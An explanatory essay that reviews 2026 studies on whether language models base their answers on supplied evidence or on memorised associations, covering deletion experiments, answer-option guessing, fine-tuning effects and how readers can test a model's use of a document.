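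It is hard to establish which evidence an answer needs. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In 46 of them, at least one question depended on a word that appeared in only one example, such as the Pali word *hoti* ("is"). The researchers deleted such examples and told three leading models to decline if they lacked information. The models rarely declined and often answered correctly.

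Majmudar and Filatova counted only whole words, but in many languages the stem or ending of a deleted word appears in other examples. Some of the puzzles they classed as unsolvable may therefore have been solvable, so the result may not be due to memory, even though the puzzles had been public for years.

### When the name is enough

In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) varied names and data separately. They gave Claude Opus 5 the names of a gene and a disease, along with a dossier of genetic data, and asked whether a drug programme aimed at that gene had progressed beyond phase 2 trials. Always giving the more common answer would score 52% on the 286 cases.

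The model was right 78% of the time with the full prompt. It was right 53% of the time when the names were hidden but the numbers were unchanged, and 84% of the time when the names were kept but the dossier was deleted.

The dossier provided hardly any evidence, so this result doesn't show that the language model ignores evidence. A simple statistical model trained on the dossier's genetic data did no better than always giving the more common answer. The deletion also shortened the prompt and changed its format. Compared with no dossier, giving the language model another case's dossier or one with scrambled numbers lowered accuracy too. When the researchers added a line that gave the right outcome 95% of the time, the language model followed it in 99% of cases and scored 96%.

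The names probably helped the model remember recorded outcomes. Brilli and Georgila asked it to recall each outcome instead of predicting it, and allowed it to answer "unknown". Of the 238 answers it gave, 84% were correct and 94% matched its predictions. It could also roughly recall how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which is hard to work out from biology. But hiding the names also prevented the model from using biological knowledge linked to them, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

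Their second experiment used better evidence. It had 96 questions about research papers, each with a passage that contained the answer. The researchers deleted more and more of the passage's words but never the names in it, and compared the results with a version that hid the names:

| Passage words deleted | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0 points |
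| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 53.1% | 39.6% | 13.5 |

The names made no difference while the passage was complete, and they mattered more as more of it was removed. The model may have relied on the names only when text was missing, or their influence may have been about the same throughout. In the last row, the names multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7. The same factor would give differences of 0.7, 2.8 and 7.7 points in the other rows, which is close to what the researchers found. A difference of 0.7 points is less than one question out of 96, so the influence of the names would not show up while the passage was complete.

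### Guesses from the answer format

The options in a multiple-choice question can give away the answer without any evidence. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the four options from each question in a Ukrainian exam for judges. After he removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right, where chance is 25%.

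Some models score above chance just by favouring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time and scored 29%, because A was the right answer slightly more often than the other options. Ovcharov checked for this by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so that a model that chooses only by position averages exactly 25%. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above that, so it was responding to the content of the options.

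One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option, "perform minor everyday transactions", is the wording of the Ukrainian Civil Code, and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A model that chooses the right option because its wording is more familiar is relying on a stock phrase, much like "theory of relativity", but the phrase is familiar because it is the law. For this question, it is almost impossible to tell whether a model used stored knowledge, an association or a guess from the options.

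The set of allowed answers can also affect whether a model keeps its answer after a deletion. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models judge whether a document supported a claim, refuted it or gave too little information, and cite the sentences they relied on. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on claims checked against Wikipedia:

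| Training | Initial accuracy | Share of that accuracy lost after the first deletion |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 83.1% | 44% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with evidence | 96.2% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning that included documents with the evidence deleted | 95.7% | 99% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more accurate but much less responsive to missing evidence. Deng and colleagues attribute this to stored knowledge, but the model may simply have learned not to answer "not enough information". They had excluded every claim for which that was the correct label, so it was never the right answer during ordinary fine-tuning. A better comparison would add naturally unanswerable claims to the ordinary training data.

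The third row still shows that a model can learn to withdraw a verdict when the evidence for it is removed. It also did this on scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims, where the loss after the first deletion was 92% to 96%. But its initial accuracy on the climate claims was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. The new training may have made the model too cautious with unfamiliar material.

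### The case for associations

The best argument that models answer from associations is that irrelevant cues affect their answers. Mentioning Henry's koalas changes a model's answer about Michael's favourite food, and saying that a person walked past a cosmetics store makes the model more likely to call that person "she". Models also usually still favour "relativity" after "the theory of" when Einstein has been removed from the prompt. A model that answered only from evidence would show little of this.

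Even ordinary words can affect what a model writes next. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed single words from models' chains of thought and recorded whether the most likely next word changed. In one case, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, making "significant" the most likely next word at 12.1%. The two words were close to tied, however, and swapping one adjective for another may not affect the final answer.

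But some of these influences did affect the answer. The researchers looked in each question for the word that most affected the response among those the model rated irrelevant. They then blanked out the network's stored values for that word and ran the model again. Average accuracy rose for all four models, by up to 8.9 percentage points on one set of maths problems.

Audits of multi-step questions also support the view that models answer from associations. If models still give roughly three-quarters or more of their correct answers after a required fact is removed, they had some other way to reach those answers.

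### The case for evidence

Those who think models answer from evidence can point to the size of the effects. Without the official text, models lost about two-thirds to five-sixths of their correct answers about Mexican regulation. When Windisch reversed a trial's result, the models' answers reversed too. No cue in the earlier experiments changed answers as reliably.

Kukreja and colleagues compare both kinds of influence on the same scale, though in only one example. Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin" before "The capital of Germany is" raised the raw score of "Berlin" by 4.8 points. Adding "Computers are useful" instead lowered it by less than a quarter as much, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2.

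A cue can also raise an answer's odds several times over, as LLaMA's cues did, and still leave that answer far less likely than one with clear evidence.

The two sides disagree partly because they test different questions. Multi-step question sets ask about well-known people and places, which models learned a lot about in training, whereas few models have memorised Mexican reporting thresholds. Reliance on images also varies by subject. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the accuracy that models gained from seeing the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across ten subject areas. Because the variation is so wide, no single percentage can describe how far models in general rely on evidence.

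### Why both can be true of the same answer

Evidence and associations can both add to an answer's score, and sometimes either is enough to produce the answer alone. Deleting only one then leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that deletes them one at a time would make both seem irrelevant.

Evidence can therefore affect a model without changing its answer. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) looked for such effects in four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They deleted a sentence that supported the answer and, separately, an equally long one that didn't, from the same paragraph. In their early tests, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of cases.

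They then compared the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary before and after each deletion. Their measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores, so it is zero if the pattern of scores stays the same. When the answer did not change, deleting the supporting sentence changed the pattern more than deleting the other sentence 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability of the model's own answer fell further after the supporting sentence was deleted only 54% of the time.

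So the evidence had usually changed the network's output, though mostly for words the model was never going to write. If a model still favours an answer after the evidence is removed, that doesn't mean it had ignored the evidence, although these changes don't show that the evidence caused the answer.

The lost evidence can also matter later, when a second model reads the shortened text, because that model may not have the same knowledge to fall back on. In 6 of 10 pairings of models from different families, when deleting a supporting sentence left one model's answer unchanged, it changed the other model's answer more often than deleting the unrelated sentence did.

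### What a reader can infer

A correct answer is better evidence that the model used the document when the model would have struggled to produce it otherwise. Answering "Sweden" when asked which country Astrid Lindgren came from is weak evidence that the model read anything. Giving the exact notice period in an unpublished contract is much stronger evidence, since a model is unlikely to know or guess it. To check, a reader can change the period in the contract and ask again. Whether the answer changes to match shows whether the model is using the clause or producing the answer some other way.

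A plausible explanation is weaker evidence than it seems that a model used the material it was asked about. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images but left the images out. On average, the models described details of the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. On six standard tests, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images, and their descriptions were not noticeably different from those they gave with real images. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and it should guess.

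Asking a model what influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. When Jiang and colleagues found a word whose removal changed the next word, they asked the same model whether removing it would make a difference. The model wrongly answered no in 11% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The question is hard when the removed word is as minor as "and", and few people could answer it about their own writing. Stated confidence is also a poor guide. When Brilli and Georgila gave Claude Opus 5 false names, its accuracy fell to 20%, but its average stated confidence was 71%, about the same as with the real names.

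An explanation is still useful when it points to something a reader can check. If a model quotes a clause and the clause is in the contract, the answer has support, even if the model did not use the clause to reach it. That may be enough for someone who needs to know what this contract says, but someone who plans to run the model on a thousand contracts still needs the test with altered clauses.
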